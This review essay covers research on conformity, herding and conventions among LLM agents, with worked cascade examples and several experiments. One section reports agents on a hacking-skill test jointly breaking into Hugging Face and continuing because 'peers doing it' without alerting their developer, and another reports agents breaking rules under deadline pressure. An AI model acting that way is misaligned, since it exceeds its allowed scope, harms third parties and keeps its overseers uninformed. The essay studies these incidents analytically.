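Bajaj and Tiganj also set one human against one language model. The models seldom changed their answers. When the human was an expert, between 81 and 95 per cent of the changes were towards the human, but when the human was a friend, most were towards the other language model. The human therefore had extra influence only as an expert. The experiment didn't include an expert language model, so it can't show whether models prefer human experts or just respond to the word "expert".

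These are all quiz questions put to older models. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) tested newer models in a job where the speaker's identity ought to matter. Nine models, including three versions of GPT-6 and three of Claude 5.5, checked the accounts of an invented manufacturer for a human auditor. In each case the company had recorded a figure well below what the audit team expected. It gave two reasons for the shortfall but had documents for only one, so the evidence supported an estimate halfway between the two figures.

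Once a model had reached that estimate, a human said it was too high or too low, without giving any evidence. This person was the partner in charge of the audit, a fellow auditor, or the client's finance chief. The six GPT-6 and Claude models raised their estimates in 25 per cent of trials when the partner called them too low and in 19 per cent when the fellow auditor did, compared with 4 per cent when somebody merely asked them to confirm. The finance chief had no significant effect on them. When the partner or fellow auditor wanted a lower figure, closer to the one the client had recorded, these models lowered their estimates in only 10 of 538 trials. The models differed widely. When the partner wanted a higher figure, Claude Opus 5.5 raised its estimate in 2 per cent of trials and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 50 per cent. An open model, Gemma 4 31B, lowered its estimate every time the partner called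 it too high.

Auditing standards likewise treat a partner's comment as a legitimate part of the review but do not count a client's opinion as evidence. When the finance chief hinted at a job for the auditor, eight of the nine models referred the matter to someone more senior in at least 37 per cent of trials. Wang does not try to explain why the models behave this way. They may be applying the standards of the auditing profession, as they know it from their training text, rather than those of whoever is talking to them.

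### What others do and what others approve of

Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which are what people in a group commonly do, from injunctive norms, which are what they approve or disapprove of. For example, most drivers may exceed the speed limit even if most of them think speeding is wrong.

*People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 2,671 participants. People who learned how common a behaviour was also changed their beliefs about whether others approved of it and whether it was right. If agents did the same, a bad habit that spread among them could soon seem permitted.

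Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, tested descriptive norms on 558 simulated users of a network resembling Weibo, the Chinese microblogging site. All ran on a small Qwen model. At each turn an agent saw between 7 and 33 posts and could read, like, repost or quote them. Some agents received no information about what was usual. Others were told in their instructions that the typical response was liking, at about 80 per cent, or reposting.

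The agents mostly read posts without responding, whatever the norm. When they did respond, the type of response depended largely on the norm. Reposts made up less than 2 per cent of responses when the instructions mentioned no norm, and between 62 and 83 per cent when they described reposting as typical.

This is a large effect, but the agents may not have been following anyone's example. The researchers supplied the figures in the same instructions that told the agents how to behave, so an agent could reasonably take "typical" as a hint about what it should do. Peng and colleagues counter that the agents did not copy the stated proportions. For example, liking made up 93 to 97 per cent of responses when the stated figure was 80 per cent. But an agent that tried to choose the typical action each time would overshoot in the same way.

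*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models, each acting as a purchasing assistant that had to recommend a supplier of toner cartridges. An environmental regulation favoured certified suppliers, which charged nearly twice as much as the others. When the prompt said that an audit was unlikely and the fine small, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a certified supplier 8 per cent of the time. When the prompt also said that another company had been fined, the rate rose to 92 per cent. For Gemini 3 Flash, it rose from 12 to 80 per cent.

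News that somebody else had escaped an audit had the opposite effect, lowering compliance, but the drop was significant in only two models, at 41 and 28 points. Okamoto and colleagues take this as a sign that some models treat a peer's violation as a descriptive norm. The models could equally be revising their estimate of the chance of being caught, since hearing of a fine or an escape gives them information about it. To separate the two explanations, the prompt would have to say that others were breaking the rule without saying what happened to them.

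Okamoto and colleagues came closest to this when they had an employee argue that breaking the rule was normal, which worked moderately well on some models. A tight deadline worked far better. It cut compliance to 9 per cent or less in all twelve models when enforcement was weak and there was no extra instruction to obey the law. Time pressure seems more likely than the influence of others to make these agents break rules.

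None of these experiments tests whether approval by other agents changes what an agent does. The nearest evidence comes from Bito and colleagues, who found that models followed their peers more often in an open vote. They add that small changes to the social setting may alter which group a model conforms to. If so, an agent's reference group would depend on how the setting was described, rather than carry over from one task to the next.

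### A social network for agents

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a discussion site modelled on Reddit and meant only for AI agents. Agents post, comment and vote in topical communities called submolts, while people are only supposed to watch. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that the site's own counter showed more than 2.8 million agents and 12 million comments. Most of these agents work elsewhere as personal assistants or programmers, so researchers can use the site to study whether agents adopt one another's habits when nobody has given them a common task.

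On the whole, agents don't follow one another's example. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) represented the meaning of each post as a list of numbers and tracked how posts changed over time. The average post soon became almost the same from one day to the next, but individual posts remained very different from one another, new phrases kept replacing old ones, and clusters of similar posts did not tighten. Agents' posts hardly became more like those of the agents they talked with, and hardly changed in response to feedback. No agent stayed influential for long. Li and colleagues call this "interaction without influence".

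The agents did not interact much either. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traced 148,335 agents through the site's first month. Nearly two thirds of their million posts received no comments, and both agents had commented on each other in only 2.9 per cent of pairs.

Even so, Feng and colleagues conclude that the agents develop norms and enforce them. They grouped the posts in each of 189 larger submolts by similarity and had a language model judge whether each group followed a clear pattern. About 47 per cent of the groups did, and 69 per cent of the submolts had at least one such group. But these patterns may not be norms, because agents that write about the same subject from similar instructions will produce similar posts without learning anything from one another.

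Feng and colleagues' evidence on enforcement comes from an unplanned event. On 9 February, a scheme for trading home-made tokens filled the site with 356,389 nearly identical posts, 96 per cent of that day's total. The researchers collected 886 posts that discussed the scheme in submolts devoted to other topics, and found that 305 of them complained about it. One protested that there were no actual conversations left. Some complaints came from submolts that the token posts had never reached.

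Those complaints are the clearest sign of an injunctive norm on Moltbook, but there are very few of them compared with the posts they were about. A complaint would count as enforcement in the usual sense only if it left the offenders worse off or made them stop.

Upvotes are another form of approval. Feng and colleagues report that agents, especially popular ones, posted more after their most upvoted post, and that their later posts strayed further from the interests stated in their profiles. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues. But both of Feng and colleagues' results could have simpler explanations. If an agent's most upvoted post happened to come early, most of its posts would come after it anyway. Agents' posts also generally drifted from their profiles during their first week, so some drift after a popular post was likely regardless.

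*Form Without Function* (2026) casts further doubt on upvotes, finding that they carry little information. The upvote rate and the amount of posting, commenting and spam all shifted when the platform changed the agents' instructions. Strict limits changed behaviour overnight, while softer advice had little effect. The agents' flattering tone and uniform vocabulary, which the paper attributes to the underlying models, stayed the same. On this account, most of what Moltbook's agents have in common comes from the platform's instructions and those models, and very little from one another.

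Some agents also have instructions to keep their distance from other agents. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes the rules for a cautious agent, which must treat all interactions with other agents warily, avoid strong opinions and do nothing when in doubt. Such an agent will look immune to its peers even if its model would otherwise follow them. Memory also matters, because an agent can't adapt to a conversation that is no longer in its context. Li and colleagues list Moltbook's agents as having their own memories, but *Form Without Function* describes them as operating without persistent memory. The lack of influence on Moltbook is therefore weak evidence about agents that work together for days on shared files.

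A more basic problem is that people may have written some of the posts. An agent signs up with an API key, a kind of password for software, and linking it to a human owner is optional. The key shows only that an account has permission to post, not that a model wrote the text. A person could use the key directly, or tell an agent exactly what to say. Li and colleagues treat every participant as an agent, and none of these papers measures how many posts came from people. This matters most for small samples. A few dozen people could have written a good part of 305 complaints, but they could hardly shift averages over a million posts.

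### "Peers doing it"

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a test of hacking skill jointly broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, about 1,200 agents were in contact with one another and about 700 joined the attack. Agents often recognised that the attack had nothing to do with their assignment, and most of those carried on. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

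That sounds like an agent following a descriptive norm, and it happened outside any experiment on conformity. But the agent also said the task was impossible, and models' explanations of their own behaviour are often unreliable. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that agents were unlikely to meet unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Their peers' example may have served mainly to justify what they were already doing. This would also help explain why nobody raised the alarm, since the agents most likely to object would never have joined the conversation. Because the agents that met were probably more inclined to cheat from the start, comparing them with those that didn't meet would not show how much the contact mattered.

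Developers now train models to work as subagents, which take their tasks from a lead agent. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes this training played an important role in making the agents defer to one another. Axios describes one agent that dropped a plan to contact a real person as soon as another vetoed it. If OpenAI is right, the agents were treating peers as superiors, which is closer to misplaced obedience than to conformity. An experiment could help to separate the two explanations by showing agents that are still on task a record of peers breaking the rules, and varying whether any of those peers asks them to join in. Agents that break the rules without being asked would be following an example, while agents that do so only when asked would be showing the deference that OpenAI suspects.

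## How early choices steer everyone who chooses later

In most of the tests described so far, the experimenter fixed the peers' answers in advance. When agents work together, the peers choose their own answers, and may have followed whoever answered first. Each agent that follows an early answer makes that answer look better supported to the next agent. A run of choices that grows in this way is called a cascade.

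Cascades can form even when everyone chooses rationally, as economists showed in two independent papers in 1992. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) gives the example of 100 people who choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. They all know that A is 51 per cent likely to be better, and each has also had a private tip, which may be wrong. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the one person with a tip for A goes first and chooses A. The second person can tell that the first had a tip for A. It cancels out her own tip for B, so she goes by the odds and chooses A as well. The third person learns nothing from the second's choice, because she would have chosen A with either tip, so he is in the same position as she was and also chooses A. All 100 end up at A, although their tips taken together make it almost certain that B is better.

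### A worked example

The other paper was *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). To illustrate its model, suppose that agents choose in turn between two software packages, one of which is better. Each agent first runs its own test, which picks the better package 70 per cent of the time. Agents see the earlier choices but not the earlier test results, and an agent whose evidence is evenly balanced follows its own test.

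The first agent follows its test. The second does too, even when its result conflicts with the first agent's choice and leaves its evidence balanced. The first two choices therefore reveal the first two test results.

| First two tests | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | Everyone copies the right choice |
| Both wrong | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | Everyone copies the wrong choice |
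| One right, one wrong | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 | The third agent starts afresh |

If the first two choices agree, the third agent copies them even when its own test disagrees, because the evidence is two to one against its own result. The fourth agent knows that the third would have copied whatever its own test showed, so it learns nothing from that choice and copies too, as does every agent after it. If the first two choices differ, they cancel out, and the third agent is in the same position as the first.

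The herd therefore settles on the wrong package in 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09) of cases, or about 15.5 per cent. Only 1.3 per cent of groups are still undecided after ten choices. The herd does better than one agent on its own, which is wrong 30 per cent of the time. But if 101 agents chose without seeing one another's choices and then took a majority vote, the vote would be wrong only about once in 77,000 cases. A herd of 101 agents has the same number of test results, but its choice is only as reliable as two tests that agree.

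Copying is the best choice for each agent in the herd. When the third agent's test contradicts the first two choices, the agent has a 70 per cent chance of being right if it copies them and a 30 per cent chance if it follows its own test. But copying harms the agents after it, because they never find out what its test showed. Banerjee calls this harm the "herd externality". He adds that people who did not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

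The share of wrong herds depends on what undecided agents do. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch assumed that they toss a coin, which raises the share to about 25 per cent. The second agent then sometimes copies the first against its own test, and the third can't tell that this has happened. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues point out that overconfidence can help. An agent that slightly overrates its own test will follow it instead of tossing a coin, and everyone who chooses later benefits from seeing the test's result.

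However, a slightly better-informed first agent can do harm. If its test is right 71 per cent of the time and everyone else's 70 per cent, the second agent should copy the first whatever its own test shows, and so should all the others. The herd is then wrong 29 per cent of the time, nearly twice as often as when all the tests were equally good. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which reduced the influence of the most respected judges.

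Cascades of this kind form because agents can learn little from one another's choices. If each agent could see the earlier test results, the group would almost certainly settle on the better package eventually. Finer-grained choices also help, because an agent that reports a 62 per cent chance that A is better reveals something about its own evidence, while one that just picks A may reveal nothing. A bare count of votes or downloads is therefore a poor way for agents to pool what they know.

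Herds in this model are also fragile. Suppose somebody publishes one more test result that favours the other package. If the next agent's own test also favours that package, its evidence is balanced and it leaves the herd. If its test favours the herd's choice, the herd continues. A single published result can break the herd like this even after a million agents have made the same choice, because everyone knows that all but the first few were copying. An agent that mistook those copied choices for separate opinions would barely change its view after one more test.

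### How models weigh their own evidence

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024) proved in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* that agents built on language models must eventually herd if they see one another's actions and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. In the paper's set-up, a separate procedure updates the beliefs, and models that weigh the evidence themselves may update differently.

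*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) measured how much weight nine models gave to their own evidence and to the decisions of others. In each trial a model received one private clue, such as a patient's symptom, and the decisions of one to three advisers. The prompt stated how reliable the clue and the advisers were. When clues and advisers were right about 67 or 70 per cent of the time, the models gave too little weight to both. For example, their average confidence was 78 per cent where the evidence justified 84.

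When clues and advisers were right only 55 per cent of the time, the models gave their own clue 0.81 times the weight it deserved and the advisers' decisions more than 1.55 times. An agent with those weights would copy a single predecessor whose decision contradicted its own clue. The herd could then start with the second agent and be no more accurate than the first agent. The paper calls the extra weight "normative-like", but its only evidence for this is the weights, and a model could overrate other people's decisions without any drive to fit in.

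### The Music Lab, with people and with models

In the cascade model, each group gets only one history. To measure how much early luck matters, researchers need to run history several times from the same starting point. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did this in 2006 in an experiment known as the Music Lab. *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market* (2009) reports that more than 14,000 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The researchers divided the participants among separate "worlds". Sixteen worlds showed how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song, and two showed no counts.

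The download counts made success more unequal and harder to predict, especially when the site also ranked the songs by downloads. Quality still had some influence. According to *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market* (2009), the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible.

Later experiments with people complicate this. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) describes an experiment in which the order of the list made outcomes more unpredictable than information about others' choices did. Another experiment, conducted under supervision in a computer laboratory, found no effect of social influence.

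Hashemi and colleagues repeated the Music Lab with 168,480 agents running on 13 models. They generated 48 new songs, so that no model could have learned in training which ones were popular, and gave the agents only the titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. The agent read all 48 titles, chose four songs, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Its recommendations were then added to the counts the next agent saw.

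Every model had 17 worlds, and all the agents in a world ran on the same model:

- In one independent world, 1,440 agents saw the titles in random order and no counts.
- In eight worlds with weak influence, 720 agents each saw the current counts beside the titles, still in random order.
- In eight worlds with strong influence, 720 agents each saw the counts, with the most recommended songs at the top of the list.

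The independent world served as the independent baseline. To measure how far influence moved a world away from it, Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

D = Σ p(i) × log [p(i) / q(i)]

Here p(i) is song i's share of all recommendations in the influence world, q(i) is its share in the independent world, and Σ means adding up the results for all 48 songs. They first added half a recommendation to every song's count so that no share was zero. D is zero if each song has the same share in both worlds. With only two songs, D would be about 0.37 if they split the recommendations evenly when agents chose alone and 90 to 10 under influence.

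Their other measure, unpredictability, compares the eight influence worlds with one another. If p(i, j) is song i's share in world j, then:

u(i) = the average of |p(i, j) − p(i, k)| over all 28 pairs of worlds j and k

U = the average of u(i) over all 48 songs

A song with 30 per cent of the recommendations in one world and 5 per cent in another contributes 0.25 to U for that pair of worlds. If the counts made the same few songs more popular in every world, D would be high but U would stay low. When U is high, which songs become popular depends on who happened to choose early.

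### How strongly the agents herded

Both measures rose above the baseline for all 13 models. Under weak influence, the models' average divergence was about nine times as high as in the Music Lab data, and under strong influence it was about four times as high. For the eight models that answered without reasoning first, U averaged 0.029 under strong influence, ten times their baseline. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, did not reduce the herding, so random answers are unlikely to explain it.

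The models varied widely around the averages. The non-reasoning models diverged 2.4 times as far as the five reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5 diverged about as far as people did, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far. All 13 models were less predictable than people under weak influence, but GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence.

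Hashemi and colleagues also compared two ways of predicting how popular a song would become. The table shows how strongly the songs' shares in the influence worlds correlated with their shares in the independent world, and how strongly the choices of the first 30 agents in a world correlated with those of all later agents.

| | Independent world, weak influence | Independent world, strong influence | First 30, weak influence | First 30, strong influence |
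|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Non-reasoning models | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

By this measure, the reasoning models stayed as close to their independent preferences as people did under weak influence, and stayed closer than people did under strong influence. Hashemi and colleagues' conclusion that agents are generally more prone to herding than people is therefore based mainly on the non-reasoning models. In Gemma 3 4B's strong-influence worlds, the first 30 agents' choices predicted the later shares almost perfectly (0.998), while choices in the independent world barely predicted them (0.118).

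The high correlations with the first 30 agents are weaker evidence of influence than they seem. When choosing alone, agents agreed with each other more than people did, so any 30 of them would resemble the rest to some degree even without counts. Comparing the first 30 agents of the independent world with its later agents would show how much of the resemblance comes from influence.

Models with higher scores on a general index of ability herded less, with a rank correlation of −0.85 between score and divergence under strong influence. Most of the reasoning models also had high scores, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning itself protected them. Hashemi and colleagues expect newer models to be less susceptible on simple tasks like this one. None of the 13 models belongs to the GPT-6 or Claude 5.5 generation that Wang tested on company accounts.

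### Why human herds recovered

In the cascade model, a wrong herd lasts forever unless new information arrives. The human herds in the Music Lab partly corrected themselves. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's history into two halves and found that the later downloads matched the independent ranking more closely than the earlier ones in 15 of 16 worlds. The average correlation with that ranking rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence.

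The agents showed no such pattern. Some worlds moved towards the independent ranking and others away from it, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. Even models that herded little did not reliably correct themselves. Each world ended after 720 agents, so a longer run might have shown some recovery.

Correction needs fresh evidence that people or agents act on. Somebody who listens to an unpopular song and likes it can download it, which helps the next person to find it. An agent could do the same after reading the lyrics, but it first had to pick the song from its title, and the counts influenced that choice too. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents open twelve songs instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, with a drop in all 13 models. So a good part of the herding probably came from songs that nobody opened. Even when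 agents could open twelve songs, every model was still more unpredictable under influence than on its own.

Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people is loose. Their agents read lyrics, whereas people had heard music, the songs were different, and nobody has yet run the new version with human participants. People could also sample as many songs as they liked. Each population of agents ran on one model, so the results may not carry over to mixed groups. The results also don't cover agents that discuss their choices, or tasks with a right answer.

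Another difference, which could matter more, is that people in the Music Lab downloaded songs for themselves, while the agents had to decide whether to recommend songs "to others". The number of earlier recommendations is reasonable evidence of what others like, even for an agent whose persona prefers something else, so some of what looks like excessive herding may be a sensible reading of the instructions. Asking each agent which songs its persona would want to keep could test this.

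Position bias probably works in the opposite direction. People strongly favoured songs near the top of the list even when the order was random, but most of the models did not. Some of the human herding under strong influence may therefore have been a response to position, and people may have followed the counts less than the figures suggest. Hiding or reordering the counts is an obvious remedy for both kinds of bias.

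### Trading agents that ignored the crowd

An experiment with money at stake gave a very different result. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a US Federal Reserve paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether models would show the "animal spirits" that the economist John Maynard Keynes saw in investors. They repeated a 2009 experiment by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino, in which 32 finance professionals in London traded an imaginary asset, but replaced the professionals with four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

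The asset is worth either 0 or 100, and traders act one at a time. Each has a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, which is right 70 per cent of the time. Before seeing their signals, all the traders state what they would do on white and what they would do on blue. The computer then picks one of them to trade, and the others see the trade but not the signal. A trader who would buy on white and sell on blue is following the signal. One who would make the same trade on either signal is ignoring it, and is herding if that trade is also what the majority has been doing.

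Hansen and Lee ran three versions, which differ in how the price responds to trades:

- In the full-adjustment version, the price takes in everything that earlier trades reveal, so following one's own signal is always best.
- In the slow-adjustment version, the price lags behind the trades, so copying the majority sometimes pays.
- In the fixed-price version, the price stays at 50, and copying pays once buyers outnumber sellers, or sellers buyers, by at least two.

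The fixed-price version is very close to the worked example above. The table's breakdown of the professionals' decisions comes from later slides by Hansen and Lee (2026) on the same study. All figures are percentages. Most of the remaining decisions were to trade on only one signal or not to trade.

| Version and traders | Followed own signal | Herded | Herding would have paid |
|---|---|---|---|
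| Full adjustment, professionals | 45.7 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Full adjustment, models | 61.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow adjustment, professionals | 50.9 | 6.2 | 39.5 |
| Slow adjustment, models | 97.4 | 0 | 36.6 |
| Fixed price, models | 99.7 | 0 | 38.4 |

The models never herded, even where the cascade model predicts herding. The professionals didn't herd much either, so they differed from the models by only five or six percentage points. When the professionals departed from their signals, they did so more often by refusing to trade or by trading against the majority than by herding.

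The models' explanations suggest why they didn't herd. In nearly two thirds of them, the model worked out the asset's value from its own signal alone, as 70 after a white signal or 30 after a blue one. In one case, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out most of the evidence and proposed to buy on a white signal and sell on a blue one. Hansen and Lee calculated that the earlier trades made the asset worth 96 with a white signal and 83 with a blue one, so the model should have bought in either case.

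Hansen and Lee describe the models as more rational than people, using "rational" to mean following one's own signal. The models earned less by doing so. In the slow-adjustment version, they earned an average of 3.8 units of the experiment's currency. When the prompt told them each time herding was optimal, they herded in 47 per cent of decisions and earned 15.

The same stubbornness would be useful to a group, because an agent that always follows its own signal reveals that signal to everyone who chooses later, much as the overconfident agents do in the cascade model. If banks tune their trading agents to earn as much as possible, as Hansen and Lee expect, the banks may train the agents out of it.

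The agents' independence also depended on how the experiment presented the signals. When Hansen and Lee made red the good signal and green the bad one, the model bought on bad news or sold on good in a quarter of all decisions in the slow-adjustment version. Llama 3 began to ignore its signal and sometimes herded.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The trading agents each had a private signal with a stated accuracy, which they could turn into a price with one line of arithmetic. Most of them did only this calculation. The agents in the music experiment had to choose from titles such as "Moonlight Laundry" and "Cactus in the Rain", and the prompt gave only a list number and a count of recommendations beside each title. Models may rely on whatever in the prompt gives them an answer most easily. If so, they would follow their own signal in the trading task and the crowd in the music task.

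Other evidence from finance fits this explanation. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, contrasts the Federal Reserve result with a study called Fin-Bias, in which models copied analysts' ratings when these appeared in their context. Models can copy a rating or a recommendation count directly, but they have to interpret a list of past trades. Researchers could test the explanation by adding a summary such as "six of eight traders bought" to the trading task, or by giving each music agent a private quality score of known accuracy.

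The trading rounds were also shorter, with eight steps against 720 agents in each music world, so an early lead had less time to grow. Hansen and Lee also tried rounds of twenty steps, but the models still didn't herd when the price lagged behind the trades. Their four models were older than most of the reasoning models in the music experiment, and newer ones might herd more because they make better use of the trading history.

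A group can also fail to herd because its early members give the others no clear signal to follow. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes models' attempts to reproduce an experiment in which four consumers decide in turn whether to buy a product. Some of them know its quality, and the others have to infer it from the waiting time, which grows as more people buy. No model reproduced all the human results, partly because some of the informed agents' choices didn't reveal what they knew. Uninformed agents in such a group would look independent even if they were ready to follow any clear signal.

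*AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that optimistic beliefs have spread and produced price bubbles in simulated markets with up to 1,000 agents. It is still unclear whether agents would behave this way with real money. Economists have long had ways to measure herding in real markets from investors' trades, but the survey found no study that applied these methods to live trading by AI agents.

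## How a population of agents settles on one convention

In the cascade model and the music experiment, each agent chose only once. Agents that work together for longer choose repeatedly, so a group that starts out divided can still end up doing the same thing. The result is a convention if another choice would have worked just as well, as with people driving on the left. Agents that share a repository might settle on a date format or a way of naming files.

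Most research on how agents settle on a convention uses one of two kinds of experiment. In the naming game, agents meet in pairs and know only what happened in their own recent meetings. In majority-following experiments, each agent sees what all the others currently choose.

### The naming game by hand

In the simplest mathematical version of the naming game, each agent keeps a list of possible words for an object. A speaker picks a word from its list at random. If the hearer also has that word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the hearer adds the word to its list. Populations that follow these rules end up with a single word, and every word is equally likely to win.

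Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, let language models pick the words. Each round has five steps:

1. A computer picks two agents at random from the population, which usually has 24.
2. Each agent reads the permitted names, shuffled afresh, and a record of its own last five rounds.
3. Both agents pick a name without seeing the other's pick.
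4. If the names match, each agent gains 100 points. If they differ, each loses 50.
5. Each agent adds the round to its record and drops the oldest entry if there are more than five.

The prompt describes a two-player game without mentioning a population, so the agents have no reason to aim for agreement across the whole group.

Ashery and colleagues measured how Llama 3.1 70B chooses between two names, Q and M, in its first few rounds. With no past rounds to go on, it picks M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. After one round, it nearly always repeats its choice if that matched its partner's, and otherwise nearly always switches to the name its partner used.

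In an example with four agents, agent 1 picks Q and the other three pick M in the first round. Agents 1 and 2 meet and fail to match, while agents 3 and 4 meet and match. In the second round, agent 1 meets agent 3. Agent 1 switches to M and agent 3 stays with it, so they match. Agent 2 meets agent 4 and switches to Q, but agent 4 stays with M, so agent 2 fails again. Each of these second-round picks has a probability of at least 95 per cent. The table shows what each agent remembers, with its own pick first, and how likely it is to pick M in the third round.

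| Agent | First round | Second round | Chance of picking M next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q against M | M against M | 100% |
| 2 | M against Q | Q against M | 84.8% |
| 3 | M against M | M against M | 99.9% |
| 4 | M against M | M against Q | 15.9% |

On average, the agents now pick M 75 per cent of the time. This is partly luck, because M happened to get three of the first four picks. But if every Q and M in the table were swapped, giving Q the same luck, the agents would pick Q only 62.5 per cent of the time. Most of the difference comes from agent 2. An agent goes back to M 84.8 per cent of the time after failing with M and then with Q, but goes back to Q only 45.1 per cent of the time after failing with Q and then with M.

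### A shared word and a hidden preference

All four models that Ashery and colleagues tested reached a shared name without any agent leading the process, in populations of 24 with ten letters to choose from. Three did so by population round 15, when the average agent had played at most about 30 times, while Llama 2 70B took longer. Llama 3 70B also reached a shared name in populations of 200, and with all 26 letters.

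When agents could choose from the full alphabet, they settled on A, which they overwhelmingly picked even before their first meeting. When they could choose only Q or M, none of the four models had a statistically significant preference on its own, but with every model, populations settled on M in most of the 40 runs. Llama 3 70B on its own picked Q slightly more often, in 2,565 of 5,000 trials, yet all 40 of its populations settled on M.

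Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias. The word "collective" is a little too strong, because a researcher could find the same lean in a single agent by giving it invented memories, as the worked example does. Most people would think to test the agent's first choice, but that test can't reveal the lean. The evidence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weak, because M won 26 runs to Q's 14, and a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time.

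Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn conventions. They started with a population in which every agent remembered only matches on one name, and added committed agents that always used the other name. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that switched the whole population to that other name.

| Model | Runs won by M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
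|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

With five committed agents among 24, a settled agent fails to match in about one meeting in five. If these failures are enough to make some agents switch, the others fail to match more often too, and the convention collapses. With fewer committed agents, the population stays mixed. Populations of Llama 3.1 70B agents drifted from Q to M without any committed agents.

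In a similar experiment with people, the tipping point was about 25 per cent. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to that for both names, so the human figure is a poor guide to what a population of agents can withstand. The comparison between models is rough, though, because Llama 3 70B had a memory of three rounds while the others had five, and its figures come from three runs.

### Reasons for doubt

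Part of the result is unsurprising, because the game rewards agents for matching each other. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that researchers have known since the 1990s that such rewards produce conventions. The naming game therefore can't show where agents' norms come from when nobody rewards agreement.

Models may also be reproducing the naming game's known result from their training data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues answer this objection by pointing to the collective bias and the tipping points. They had also tried random six-character strings as names and reworded the rules, and populations still favoured one name over the other. Memorising the experiment could explain why a population reaches agreement, but it could hardly explain why the population prefers M to Q.

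Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that agents can also agree because they see the options in the same order. He ran the naming game on open models and at first showed every agent the ten names in the same order. The agents favoured the same names from the start, so conventions formed without any apparent negotiation. When each agent got the names in its own random order, seven of eight models took one and a half to two and a half times as long to agree, and the eighth no longer agreed reliably. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the names for every agent in every round, so a shared order does not explain their result. But agents at work often read identical lists, and they may agree sooner than the naming game suggests because they prefer the same entry.

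### Larger groups leave less to chance

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied how the naming game changes as the population grows. Running thousands of language models for hundreds of rounds would cost too much, so they obtained and stored the model's probability of picking each word for every memory an agent could have. With two words and five remembered rounds, there are only 1,365 such memories. Simulated agents then drew their words from the stored probabilities and behaved much like agents that called the model every time.

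They used four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4) and eleven pairs of words, most of which describe people. Each population ran on one model. In groups of 24, contact changed individual preferences in three ways:

- It amplified them. Llama agents that leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" settled on "Mexican" more often than that lean would suggest.
- It created them. Llama agents that were neutral between "White" and "African" mostly settled on "African".
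- It reversed them. Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" when they had no memory of earlier rounds, but they settled on "gay" in groups of six or more.

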